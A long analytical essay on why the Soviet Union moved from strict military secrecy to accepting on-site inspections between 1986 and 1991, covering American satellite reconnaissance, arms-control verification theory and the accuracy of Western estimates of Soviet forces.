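# The declining military value of secrecy in an age of satellite reconnaissance

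## Soviet secrecy, spy satellites and the turn to inspection

For most of its existence, the Soviet Union told outsiders and its own citizens very little about its armed forces. Between 1986 and 1991, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it signed agreements that let foreign officers inspect army exercises, walk through missile bases and keep a permanent watch at the gates of a missile plant. Soviet officials used the term military glasnost, or military openness, for the wider policy of releasing military data and admitting outsiders to military sites.

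By then American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory for twenty-five years. One explanation for the Soviet turn to inspection is that satellite photography had already removed most of the military value of secrecy.

### What the Soviet state hid

Soviet military secrecy covered much more than weapon designs. In 1989, after censorship had loosened, the general in charge of military censorship said it was still easier to list what the press could not print than what it could. *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin, 1990), a report for the US Defense Department, gives his list of banned subjects: the location of units, their tables of organisation, their combat readiness, and secret models of weapons. Weapon numbers were also secret. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, did not publish a tally of its forces in Europe until January 1989.

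The published Soviet defence budget used to cover only the upkeep of the army and navy. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a study by two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, gives the fuller figures that the government released in June 1989, which put total spending at 77.3 billion roubles, including 20.2 billion for upkeep. Under the old practice, about three-quarters of that spending would have gone unpublished. Tsypkin thought even the new total was incomplete.

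The Soviet government deliberately distorted public maps. In 1989, the general who ran the army's mapping department argued that accurate maps at scales of 1:100,000 and larger should stay secret because a satellite photograph alone would not give a foreign power the exact position of what it showed. He also defended keeping some eighteenth-century maps classified. The government left whole towns off maps too. Sarov, where physicists designed nuclear weapons, had the postal name Arzamas-16, and nobody could enter without a pass. Under Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, sharing unclassified professional information with a foreigner became a crime.

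### Why it hid so much

The Soviet military had once been less secretive. In the 1920s and early 1930s, Soviet military journals discussed tactics and technology fairly frankly, German engineers designed guns for the Red Army, and as late as 1936 Western observers watched a major exercise near Kiev.

The purges of the late 1930s did much to end that. Stalin's police accused tens of thousands of officers of spying for foreign powers, and Tsypkin argues that this left later generations of officers with a reflex against telling anyone anything. On 22 June 1941, Germany attacked by surprise and nearly defeated the Soviet Union. In the nuclear age, Soviet planners reasoned that if a surprise attack with tanks and aircraft had almost succeeded, one with nuclear weapons could bring down a superpower. Secrecy denied information to an attacker and preserved the Soviet army's own chance of surprise.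 The army had used surprise against Japan in Manchuria in 1945, after a deception plan helped hide the movement of large forces across the country.

After the war, Stalin did not want the outside world to understand how weak the victorious Soviet Union was. Tsypkin describes an army that had long been behind its rivals in technology and wealth, and that used concealment to make up part of the difference.

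In July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Moscow refused. By Kokeyev and Androsov's account, the Soviets objected that the pictures would help the United States aim its nuclear weapons more accurately. The Americans had many times more of those weapons, so better aim might have let them destroy the Soviet nuclear force in a single first strike. The worry was reasonable, since satellite photographs and intercepted signals later became the main source for American target planning, according to *Technology and politics*, a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI of how states check compliance with treaties.

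But Soviet caution about inspectors came from a worry about inferiority, and the inferiority did not last. Kokeyev and Androsov concede that this caution became an anachronism once the Soviet and American arsenals had drawn level, around 1970. They were writing as officials of the ministry that had just changed the policy, so the judgment suited them, but the evidence that the arsenals had drawn level does not depend on it.

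The Soviet regime also had domestic reasons for secrecy. Secrecy helped the regime look powerful to its own citizens and hid favouritism and mismanagement in the officer corps from them. American satellite photography could not weaken these reasons.

### How the satellites worked

In the late 1950s the United States photographed Soviet territory from the U-2, a high-altitude aircraft, until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. Its replacement, the CORONA satellite programme, first returned pictures successfully on 18 August 1960, according to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The CIA says that mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. It came during a dispute in Washington over how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

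CORONA satellites took pictures on film that had to be returned to Earth. The satellite ejected the exposed film in a capsule, and an Air Force plane caught the capsule over the Pacific as it descended by parachute. The film then had to be developed and taken to analysts. The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance* puts the whole delay at days to weeks. In August 1968 a CORONA satellite photographed Soviet forces preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film came back after the invasion.

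A picture's resolution is roughly the smallest distance on the ground at which two objects still show up as two. SpaceFromSpace's *Declassified satellite programs* lists CORONA's best resolution as 6 feet, or 1.8 metres. At that resolution a bomber with a 50-metre wingspan stretches across more than 25 distinguishable points, so an analyst can count bombers on an airfield but cannot see a person. CORONA therefore searched wide areas for new construction, and from 1963 a second satellite called GAMBIT took close-up pictures of chosen sites. The resolution of GAMBIT's first version improved from four feet to two by 1967.

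The KH-11, which the NRO first launched on 19 December 1976, eliminated the delay. Instead of film, it used solid-state detectors that turned the light from the telescope into an electronic signal. The satellite sent the signal up to a relay satellite in a much higher orbit, which passed it down to a ground station in the United States. The link between the two satellites used a frequency that does not penetrate the atmosphere, so Soviet receivers on the ground could not tell when the KH-11 was transmitting. Pictures reached Washington within minutes, a speed usually called "near-real-time".

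Photographs let American analysts count Soviet missile silos and measure their size, but showed much less about the missiles inside. To learn about those, analysts used telemetry, the measurements that a missile on a test flight radios back to its engineers. The United States picked up Soviet telemetry with antennas on land, on ships and in orbit. The orbiting collectors included JUMPSEAT, a satellite series that began in 1971 and whose existence the NRO (2026) made public only this January. The War Zone's *Top Secret Spy Satellite Declassified By National Reconnaissance Office* lists missile telemetry among the signals the JUMPSEAT satellites gathered. From such data, analysts could work out a missile's throw-weight, the load it can carry to its target, and improve their estimates of its accuracy.

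Satellite photography was harder to defeat than intercepting telemetry, because hiding a silo from a camera takes elaborate camouflage, while telemetry can be encrypted. SIPRI reports that the Soviet Union began to encrypt its test signals in the mid-1970s, after its spies had learned how much American satellites were picking up.

### National technical means and on-site inspection

Arms-control treaties called these systems national technical means (NTM), a discreet term for a state's own remote tools for watching another state, chiefly satellites, radars and signals interception. On-site inspection checks compliance by sending people onto the other state's territory and into its facilities. NTM work without the observed state's help, provided it does not interfere with them, whereas inspectors need that state to grant them visas, escort them and let them into its facilities.

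Moscow at first called American spy satellites a breach of international law, no different from the U-2, but dropped the objection in 1963 without explaining why. SIPRI's best guess is that Soviet leaders had seen how useful such satellites would be to them. It probably also helped that Washington did not publicly admit until 1978 that it was photographing the Soviet Union from orbit.

In May 1972 the understanding went into writing. Two agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that month. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. The other was an Interim Agreement that capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Article XII of the ABM Treaty lays down the rules on checking, and the Interim Agreement repeats them:

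- Each side uses its own NTM to satisfy itself that the other is complying.
- Neither side interferes with the other's NTM.
- Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means".

The third rule exempts current practices in construction, assembly and repair. A state that already built its submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but it could not put up a new roof to hide them from the cameras.

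The negotiators had shaped the agreements around these rules. A State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The Interim Agreement therefore limited things that a camera could count. It did not limit warheads, which sit out of sight under the nose of the missile. On the day it was signed, the Soviet Union had 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054. Kokeyev and Androsov were confident that the other side would detect even one extra silo at once, because the digging is visible and takes a long time.

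None of the treaties defines NTM. American negotiators did not want to list their secret systems, and feared that any system left off a list would lose its protection. By the usual American account, Soviet negotiators did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries. Moscow also held that watching for compliance was lawful but gathering other intelligence was not, a distinction that nobody could apply in practice because the same photograph served both purposes. These ambiguities left the status of telemetry unclear. SALT II, the follow-on treaty of 1979, allowed each side to encrypt its test signals except where encryption impeded verification, and the two governments then quarrelled over which encryption did so.

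The Soviet Union had promised not to hide new missile silos from American satellites, but it had not promised to let Americans in. Kokeyev and Androsov point out that on-site inspection had once been a Soviet idea, which Moscow put into a draft disarmament treaty in March 1928, when the US government firmly opposed foreign inspectors on its own soil. After 1945 the two countries swapped positions. The Soviet Union held that inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage, and in 1959 Nikita Khrushchev proposed full access for inspectors once the world had disarmed completely, and until then only as much as the disarmament already carried out would justify. A 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions provided for access to the explosion sites, but it was still unratified when Kokeyev and Androsov wrote. SALT II relied on NTM alone, as the 1972 agreements had.

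### The reversal

Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. His circle called its foreign-policy ideas "new thinking" and held that security had to be mutual and largely political. The steps that followed came quickly, in contrast to the refusal of 1955.

- July 1955: Eisenhower offered Open Skies at the Geneva summit, and the Soviet government turned it down.
- 15 January 1986: Gorbachev published a programme for abolishing nuclear weapons. It accepted both NTM and on-site inspection as means of checking, and offered to negotiate any further measures that might be necessary.
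- September 1986: the Stockholm document, an agreement among 35 states on military activities in Europe, gave each of them a right to inspect exercises on the others' territory. Tsypkin calls it the first obvious application of the new thinking to military affairs.
- December 1987: Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It provided for 13 years of inspections, at missile bases and in the missile industry.
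- July 1991: Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START, which cut the long-range arsenals and extended inspection to them. It also banned most encryption of telemetry, something the two sides had agreed in principle at the 1987 summit.

Soviet governments treated foreign inspectors as spies for three decades, including more than twenty years after they had stopped objecting to American spy satellites. Then, in under two years and while the Cold War was still going on, they agreed to let inspectors in.

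## The argument and its premises

American satellites can explain the Soviet turn to inspection only with the help of some further claims about how Western planners and Soviet leaders reacted. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. American satellites already revealed most of what Soviet military secrecy protected.
2. What stayed hidden made Western planners assume the worst. They planned from worst-case estimates, which put Soviet forces near the top of the range that the evidence allowed.
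3. Those estimates fed Western arming, and this made the Soviet Union less secure.
4. Soviet leaders understood this and acted on it.

The conclusion is that military openness did the Soviet Union little harm or benefited it, and that its leaders chose openness for that reason. Kokeyev and Androsov made part of this argument themselves when they wrote that Soviet concealment often led to decisions based on the "worst version".

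The claim that a state loses nothing by openness rests on different premises from the claim that it gains by it. In 1955, secrecy about the location of Soviet bases protected a weaker nuclear force from a first strike. Once American satellites had photographed those bases, an inspector could add little to what Washington knew about where they were. Premise 1 is therefore enough to support the first claim, at least for bases. But it gives a state no reason to be open. Governments don't necessarily do something just because they lose nothing by it, and inspectors are at least a nuisance to the officers who have to escort them.

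The claim that a state gains from openness needs both premise 2 and premise 3. Premise 2 alone is not enough, because a government may want its rivals to overestimate it, as Stalin did after 1945. If inflated estimates of Soviet strength mostly made Western governments cautious, secrecy served its purpose, but according to premise 3, those estimates mostly led Western governments to buy weapons.

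Premise 4 is about what Soviet leaders believed, and it could be false even if the other three were true. They might have opened their bases to save money, or to get a treaty they wanted for other reasons, without thinking about Western estimates.

### The launcher example

Premises 1 and 2 are in tension, because where satellite images are clear, secrecy neither hides anything nor inflates anyone's estimate.

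Suppose a state has 100 missile launchers and keeps the number secret. Its rival has poor intelligence and knows only that the number is between 80 and 300, with every number in that range equally likely. To be safe, the rival's planners prepare for the 90th percentile, the figure that has a nine in ten chance of being high enough. The range is 220 launchers wide, so they plan for 80 + 0.9 × 220 = 278 launchers. Secrecy has led them to plan for 178 more launchers than the state has.

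Once the rival has satellites, the range narrows to between 95 and 115 launchers. The cautious planners, using the same rule, now estimate 95 + 0.9 × 20 = 113, which exaggerates the number by 13 launchers instead of 178.

Before the satellites, the state could have lowered its rival's planning figure by 178 launchers by proving the true number, but it would also have given away a real secret. After the satellites, proving the number reveals almost nothing and gains the state almost nothing. At neither point does openness about launchers bring a large advantage while giving away very little. The argument is consistent only if premises 1 and 2 cover different military facts.

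Both kinds of fact can apply to the same weapon. Suppose satellites show that a state has exactly 100 launchers, but cannot show how many warheads each missile carries. If a rival thinks any load from 1 to 10 is equally likely, and the same for every missile, its 90th-percentile estimate is 9.1 warheads per missile, or 910 in all. If the true load is 3, the state has only 300 warheads, so a rival planning for the 90th percentile prepares for about three times the real force despite knowing the exact number of launchers.

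Openness can also lead a rival to prepare for more weapons, if the true number is higher than the one it plans for. A state with 290 launchers benefits slightly from secrecy when its rival estimates that it has between 80 and 300 and plans for 278.

The value of secrecy depends on whether a military fact is a seen item, meaning that outside observation already reveals it, or an unseen item.

| Kind of item | What secrecy does | What openness does |
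|---|---|---|
| Seen | Hides little and inflates little | Costs nothing and changes little |
| Unseen, and less alarming than the rival's estimate | Inflates the estimate | Pays, because the rival lowers its estimate |
| Unseen, and more alarming than the estimate or more embarrassing | Hides a strength or a weakness | Does harm, so secrecy still pays |

A state may want to hide a military weakness because it is embarrassing, even if revealing it would alarm rivals less than their own estimates do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives an example from the British archives. In 1932 the Admiralty advised against international arms inspections because some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers worried as much about an ally finding out as an enemy. Britain had promised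 in the Locarno treaty to help France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth.

A state therefore gains by correcting an overestimate if its rivals would respond by buying fewer weapons, but not if they would press harder or if its allies would lose confidence. Premise 3 rests on the uncertain assumption that, by the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union's rivals would have bought fewer weapons had they known the truth.

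### Silence as bad news

Under some conditions, assuming the worst is the correct inference, as two economists showed in 1981 in work on salesmen. Premise 2 therefore need not depend on generals being nervous.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller cannot lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers always assume the worst consistent with what he says, so he does best to tell them everything.

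Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman therefore discloses everything.

The same reasoning applies to the launchers. Suppose that each state might have anywhere from 80 to 300 launchers, wants to look as harmless as possible, and can prove its number. A state with 80 will prove it, since silence would group it with states that have more. The rival then knows that any silent state has at least 81, so a state with exactly 81 has the same reason to prove its number. This continues up the range until only a state with 300 has no reason to speak. The rival should therefore plan for 300 launchers when facing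 any silent state, which is a harsher assumption than the cautious planners' 278.

This is the strongest theoretical support for premise 2, but it depends on conditions that the Soviet case met only in part.

- **Others can check the claim cheaply.** Grossman assumes that anyone can count the apples after the sale. Where checking or explaining costs too much, he finds that buyers judge all sellers alike unless the sellers have something else to offer, such as a warranty. A Soviet announcement about missile numbers would not have been much use to American planners if they had no way of confirming it. Silence about a fact that nobody could prove was not evidence of anything.
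- **The listener can tell when something is missing.** Milgrom points out that his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." No government can easily prove that it has no further bases.
- **Communication is free and unlimited.** Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer learns only that the rest are no better. A government that shows visitors a handful of bases can choose them in the same way.
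- **The listener knows which way the speaker wants to push.** Every seller wants buyers to believe in more apples. A government may want to look harmless to its rival and strong to its allies or its own citizens, and then silence could be hiding either too much or too little.
- **Disclosure has no other cost.** If telling the truth is dangerous for some unrelated reason, an innocent party may keep quiet too.

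Iraq shows what can go wrong when the last condition fails. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. Saddam Hussein had good reason to do so, because the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate one job without learning about the other. Senior American officials took his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons. In 2002 American intelligence concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

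The condition about checking matters most for the Soviet case, because it makes inspectors useful even for facts that a government would gladly publish. Without inspectors, a reassuring Soviet number was an unverified claim. Planners who assumed the worst out of caution, rather than because of Soviet silence, would also have needed proof before they lowered their estimates. Openness about unseen items could therefore be useful only if it included some way of checking.

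### The price of letting inspectors in

Inspectors who come to count missiles will also notice other things. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit arms. Any agreement has to let each side see enough to be sure the other is complying, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. An article in War on the Rocks has since applied the same trade-off to agreements on AI.

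Their model has two states. State B can arm in secret, and state A can respond with war or with arms of its own. The two can also make a deal in which B refrains from arming and A gives it better terms in return. The deal holds only if B would lose more by cheating than it would gain. With no inspectors, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A success reveals itself, so the bracket on the left is the total chance that the cheating comes to light. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or war, and the most that A can offer B for complying. On the right, W is the value of B's position once it has armed, V is its value after A has caught and punished B, and k is the cost of the attempt.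 δ discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the left side larger. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest sufficient level of monitoring the transparency requirement.

If A's own satellites and spies meet the requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If they do not, B has to let A see more. But B must also meet the security requirement, which is that it not reveal so much that A would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only when the access that satisfies A is less than the access that endangers B. How often this happens depends largely on what Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets, which are other things worth hiding in the same place. Military bases have many such secrets, while civilian reactors have few.

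American officials recognised the problem early. In a 1951 estimate, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The CIA expected each side to learn "collateral" information about matters outside the agreement. It thought the United States would learn relatively more because Soviet society was so closed, but that the Soviet Union would gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research. It recommended limits on what inspectors could see.

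In this model, premise 1 means that satellites had made the security requirement easy to meet. If A already knows everything of military value at a base, A's inspectors cannot learn anything dangerous there. Coe and Vaynman show that in the extreme case, where inspection reveals nothing that A could exploit, the two sides can find a deal no matter how tempting it is to cheat.

But satellites also help A to meet the transparency requirement by itself, without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman compare two negotiations to show this. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check. The Soviet government refused the inspectors, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. The SALT agreements of 1972 succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit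 satellites with the difference, but this is a little too simple. CORONA had been flying for four years by 1964, so what changed was how good the satellites were and how far Washington trusted them. The appendix also notes that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse. The comparison is more persuasive about what the two sides chose to limit. They moved from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which could be counted in satellite photographs.

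So premise 1 does not predict inspections for the items it describes best. Satellites made inspectors at missile silos harmless, but also unnecessary. Inspectors are useful for checking something that satellites cannot, in a place where they will not see much else that matters. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty met these conditions, or the negotiators made sure that they did. The missiles were small, and their crews could move them at night. One Soviet plant made both a banned missile and a similar-looking permitted one, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the gate that could tell them apart without revealing the details of the permitted missile. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two governments had come to see the risk of inspections as mild. The scanner was a large part of the reason, so satellites alone do not explain why openness became less risky.

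Coe and Vaynman's argument gives less support to the claim that openness was advantageous. They assume something close to Grossman's result, that a state will already have revealed any fact whose disclosure would help it, with or without an agreement. In their model, a state gains from openness only through the agreement it makes possible. If the assumption is right, it is hard to see why Moscow would have waited until 1986 to correct estimates that were hurting it.

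There are at least two possible answers. One is that Moscow could not have proved the reassuring facts without inspectors, and admitting them carried its own risks. The other is that earlier Soviet leaders did not think the estimates were hurting them, either because they had not noticed or because they liked to look strong. If the second answer is right, the argument depends mostly on premise 4. American satellites had been good enough to verify SALT since 1972, so a change in Soviet leaders' beliefs would explain the fourteen-year delay much better than a change in what satellites could detect.

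### Revealing a strength

A state may also reveal a secret to frighten its rival. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) starts from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone about it. Because potential attackers do not know the device exists, it cannot deter them.

Secret military capabilities are hard to use to impress a rival, because many of them stop working once the rival knows about them. A navy that has learned to track enemy submarines could impress the enemy by saying so, but the enemy would then make its submarines quieter. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20) that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes do. A state is more likely to reveal a capability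 if it could duplicate it, since losing the original would then do less harm, or if it doubts that the rival could find an effective countermeasure.

This qualifies the last row of the table. If the aim is to deter, it can be worth revealing an unseen item that is more alarming than the rival's estimate. But Tsypkin describes Soviet openness under Gorbachev as partly meant to make the country look less threatening, and deterrence was not its main purpose. A government trying to look less threatening has little reason to reveal a frightening weapon, and still less if the weapon depends on secrecy and would be hard to replace.

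## What satellites could and could not see

Premise 1, that American satellites already revealed most of what Soviet secrecy protected, is true of only some military facts. People at the time exaggerated both the abilities and the limits of satellites. In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, Krass (1985) complained of enthusiasts who said that satellites could read car number plates, and of "professional fear-mongers" who dreamed up ways to defeat every sensor. By about 1985, American knowledge stood roughly as follows.

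| Item | Main American source | What Washington knew |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Satellite photographs | Number and location, almost exactly |
| Missile submarines | Photographs of shipyards and ports | Number and launch tubes, but not from photographs where they were at sea |
| Heavy bombers | Photographs of airfields | Number, but not the weapons each would carry |
| Large radars | Photographs and intercepted signals | Location and size, with some disputes about purpose |
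| Test sites | Photographs and telemetry | Location, and most long-range missile tests |
| Factories | Photographs | Location and floor area, but output only roughly |
| Mobile missiles | Photographs of bases | Launchers to within about a tenth, but not their positions on patrol |
| Stored missiles | Inference | Estimates that differed by a factor of two |
| Warheads per missile | Telemetry and radar tracking of tests | The number tested, but not always the number deployed |
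| Missile accuracy | Telemetry | Estimates on which agencies disagreed |
| Weapons research | Photographs of laboratories and ranges | Some locations, but little about progress |
| Biological weapons | Scattered human reports | Suspicion, with the scale badly underestimated |
| Troop quality | Emigrants and the Soviet press | General impressions |
| Intentions | Inference from all of these | Informed guesses |

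### Weapons that analysts could count

Missile silos were the easiest things for satellites to see. *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David, 2016) lists 1,485 operational Soviet intercontinental missiles of five types at the end of 1973, based on intelligence reports of the time. Analysts could often tell a missile's type from the size of its silo, because the heavy SS-9 needed a larger one than the SS-11.

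In the National Intelligence Estimate of April 1985, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985), the US intelligence agencies agreed on a count of some 2,500 deployed Soviet long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet government later declared a total of 2,500 for START, as of September 1990. The figures are five years apart, but new launchers mostly replaced old ones in that time.

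From 1971 the HEXAGON satellite took over CORONA's searches of wide areas, using sharper cameras (Schultz, McDonald and Widlake, 2012, in *National Reconnaissance*). Satellites photographed missile submarines under construction at Severodvinsk, the largest Soviet submarine yard, and by the mid-1970s American analysts estimated that the Soviet navy had 78 of them, carrying 815 missiles. Once a submarine was at sea, the US Navy had to follow it with underwater microphones.

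Photographs of large installations were most useful when analysts had something to compare them with. At the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan, a GAMBIT satellite photographed a prototype launch site for anti-missile interceptors that was identical to eight sites under construction around Moscow.

In 1981 the Soviet Union began building a facility on a mountaintop near Dushanbe, in the far south of the country, that didn't match anything familiar to American analysts. American satellites followed its construction, but in 1985 most US intelligence agencies thought the evidence best fitted a weapon for attacking satellites with either a laser or radio waves. They considered a station for watching objects in deep space somewhat less likely, while the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the Army thought the evidence was too thin to judge. The facility turned out to be a station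 for watching space.

Missile production was similarly hard to observe. Analysts could find a missile plant and measure its buildings. They could see a submarine leave its yard, but missiles left their factories in closed containers. The agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy 16,000 to 21,000 long-range warheads by the mid-1990s if it expanded without restraint. The range was wide partly because they were unsure of Soviet production capacity.

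### The SS-20 count

The SS-20 was a three-warhead missile that travelled on a road vehicle and could reach targets across Europe and much of Asia. The Soviet Union began deploying it in the late 1970s and agreed to destroy it under the INF Treaty. Because the treaty required each side to declare its missiles, American estimates of the SS-20 force can be compared with Soviet figures.

The errors for launchers were moderate. Satellites had recorded more new SS-20 bases under construction in 1984 than in any earlier year, and the agencies forecast 477 to 540 deployed launchers by 1987. The Soviet Union declared 405. The forecast was 18 to 33 per cent too high, partly because the agencies had to guess what the Soviets would build next. The Pentagon's published count of launchers already in place was 441, 9 per cent above the declared figure.

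Stored missiles were much harder to estimate. The treaty's data exchange, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, lists 826 Soviet intermediate-range missiles of all types and 650 second stages. Of those types, only the SS-20 had two stages, so the Soviet Union had declared 650 SS-20s, of which 405 were deployed and 245 were not.

The competing American estimates appear in an article by Peter Samuel in the *New York City Tribune* of 4 February 1988. The article is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Samuel relied on unnamed officials, so the figures are less certain than those in the treaty.

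| Who made the estimate | SS-20 missiles | Compared with the declared 650 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 | 8 to 15 per cent too low |
| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 | 8 per cent too high |
| Draft NIE, early 1988 | 950 | 46 per cent too high |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1,000 to 1,200 | 54 to 85 per cent too high |

The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, based its missile estimate largely on assumption. The Pentagon had always assumed that each launcher had at least one spare missile for a second firing. That gave 800 to 900 missiles in the field, and the DIA added 200 to 300 in storage. The declared figures work out at 1.6 missiles per launcher, but some DIA estimates assumed five, which would have meant more than 2,000 missiles.

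The agencies had already disagreed about reloading in the 1985 NIE. Most of them expected Soviet crews to reload many SS-20s during a nuclear war, but the State Department's analysts believed that Soviet war plans did not include reloading. Satellites could not photograph missiles inside the sheds, so an analyst's estimate of how many were there could depend on his view of Soviet war plans.

The DIA's number was awkward for a government trying to get the treaty through the Senate, and according to Samuel's sources, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed the head of the agency to lower it. He refused, saying that no new intelligence had cast doubt on it. Treaty opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms used the DIA's figures to argue that Moscow was hiding up to 300 missiles.

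The declared figure has held up well. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20s in May 1991, and Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* gives the final total as 654, four more than originally declared. No evidence of a hidden SS-20 force has emerged since.

Inspectors could not have proved that no hidden missiles existed. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms-control adviser, admitted this in a December 1987 speech in the same CIA file. He argued that it mattered little to the treaty, because satellites could detect the testing, crew training and base maintenance the Soviets needed to keep such missiles usable, even if they could not find the missiles themselves.

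### Missiles on patrol

Soviet officials were still counting on concealment at the end of the 1980s. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept a note on mobile long-range missiles in his papers. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, translated it and thinks it dates from about 1990, or possibly 1988.

The note describes 267 Soviet mobile missiles, 243 on road vehicles and 24 on trains. A division of road-mobile missiles had a patrol area of 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres, about the size of Denmark. A division of missile trains had up to 10,000 kilometres of track. Normally only about a fifth of the force was away from its bases, but in a crisis all of it would leave. Soviet planners expected the missiles to survive an American attack and then strike up to 80 targets in the United States.

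The planners did not think that American satellites threatened this in the late 1980s. They believed the United States had two KH-11s and one other imaging satellite. Podvig suspects that their information about the third was out of date, since its name seems to refer to a programme that had ended in 1984. American officials had reached much the same view. Samuel reported that, according to most internal assessments, the United States had very little chance of finding mobile missiles that the Soviet Union wanted to hide.

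The note predicted that concealment would fail. It forecast several radar satellites, which can work at night and through cloud, and a new generation of camera satellites. For the time being, it proposed longer patrols and electronic countermeasures, but it predicted that relying on mobile missiles would become risky around 2000. For the long term, it proposed new silos that could withstand fifty times as much pressure as the existing ones.

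This fits poorly with the argument that satellites led to openness, because the drafters foresaw the loss of a military secret and responded by proposing more concrete. They also did not have to choose between concealment and an arms agreement, since a state can publish how many mobile missiles it has without revealing where they are. START limited the area in which road-mobile missiles could operate, but Podvig calculates that the permitted area was more than ten times the area they actually used.

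### Warheads, accuracy and research

Analysts relied on flight tests to learn how many warheads a missile carried, counting the warheads it released and any further releases it simulated. In 1985 most of the agencies believed that some deployed Soviet missiles carried more warheads than the Soviets had ever tested on them, and warned that a treaty counting only the tested number could seriously understate the total.

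Bombers were harder still, because ground crews could change the load. According to Nitze, each side declared the number of warheads on each type of missile and agreed to let inspectors check, while for bombers the negotiators simply assigned a fixed number of cruise missiles to each type of aircraft.

The overall American estimate proved close. The Director of Central Intelligence's NIE of December 1988, *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s*, put Soviet long-range weapons at about 10,000, and the START declaration came to 10,271. The treaty's counting rules produced part of the declared figure, which makes the match less impressive, but it still suggests that the warhead totals were much less uncertain than the number of SS-20s in storage.

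Analysts had to estimate the accuracy of Soviet missiles by interpreting telemetry, which led to long disputes in Washington. In 1985 they disagreed on whether two warheads from the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, would have about a 70 per cent or an 80 to 85 per cent chance of destroying an American silo.

Weapons research was the least visible part of the nuclear competition. In 1985, US intelligence agencies used the Soviet laser facilities they could observe to estimate that a programme of that size would cost the United States roughly $1 billion a year. They thought two lasers at Sary Shagan might be able to attack satellites, but could not tell how well the lasers worked. They had little evidence beyond the buildings, which indicated how much effort the Soviets were making. In 1988 the agencies still reported large uncertainties about how far the Soviets had advanced and what they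 were trying to build.

### The biological weapons programme

The largest secret that satellites failed to expose was the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. It then set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines and secretly developed weapons from plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, told the US Congress in 1998 that more than 60,000 people had worked on the whole programme at its height, and that its stockpile had included hundreds of tons of anthrax. Researchers dispute some of Alibek's claims, but they agree that no other country has run one this large.

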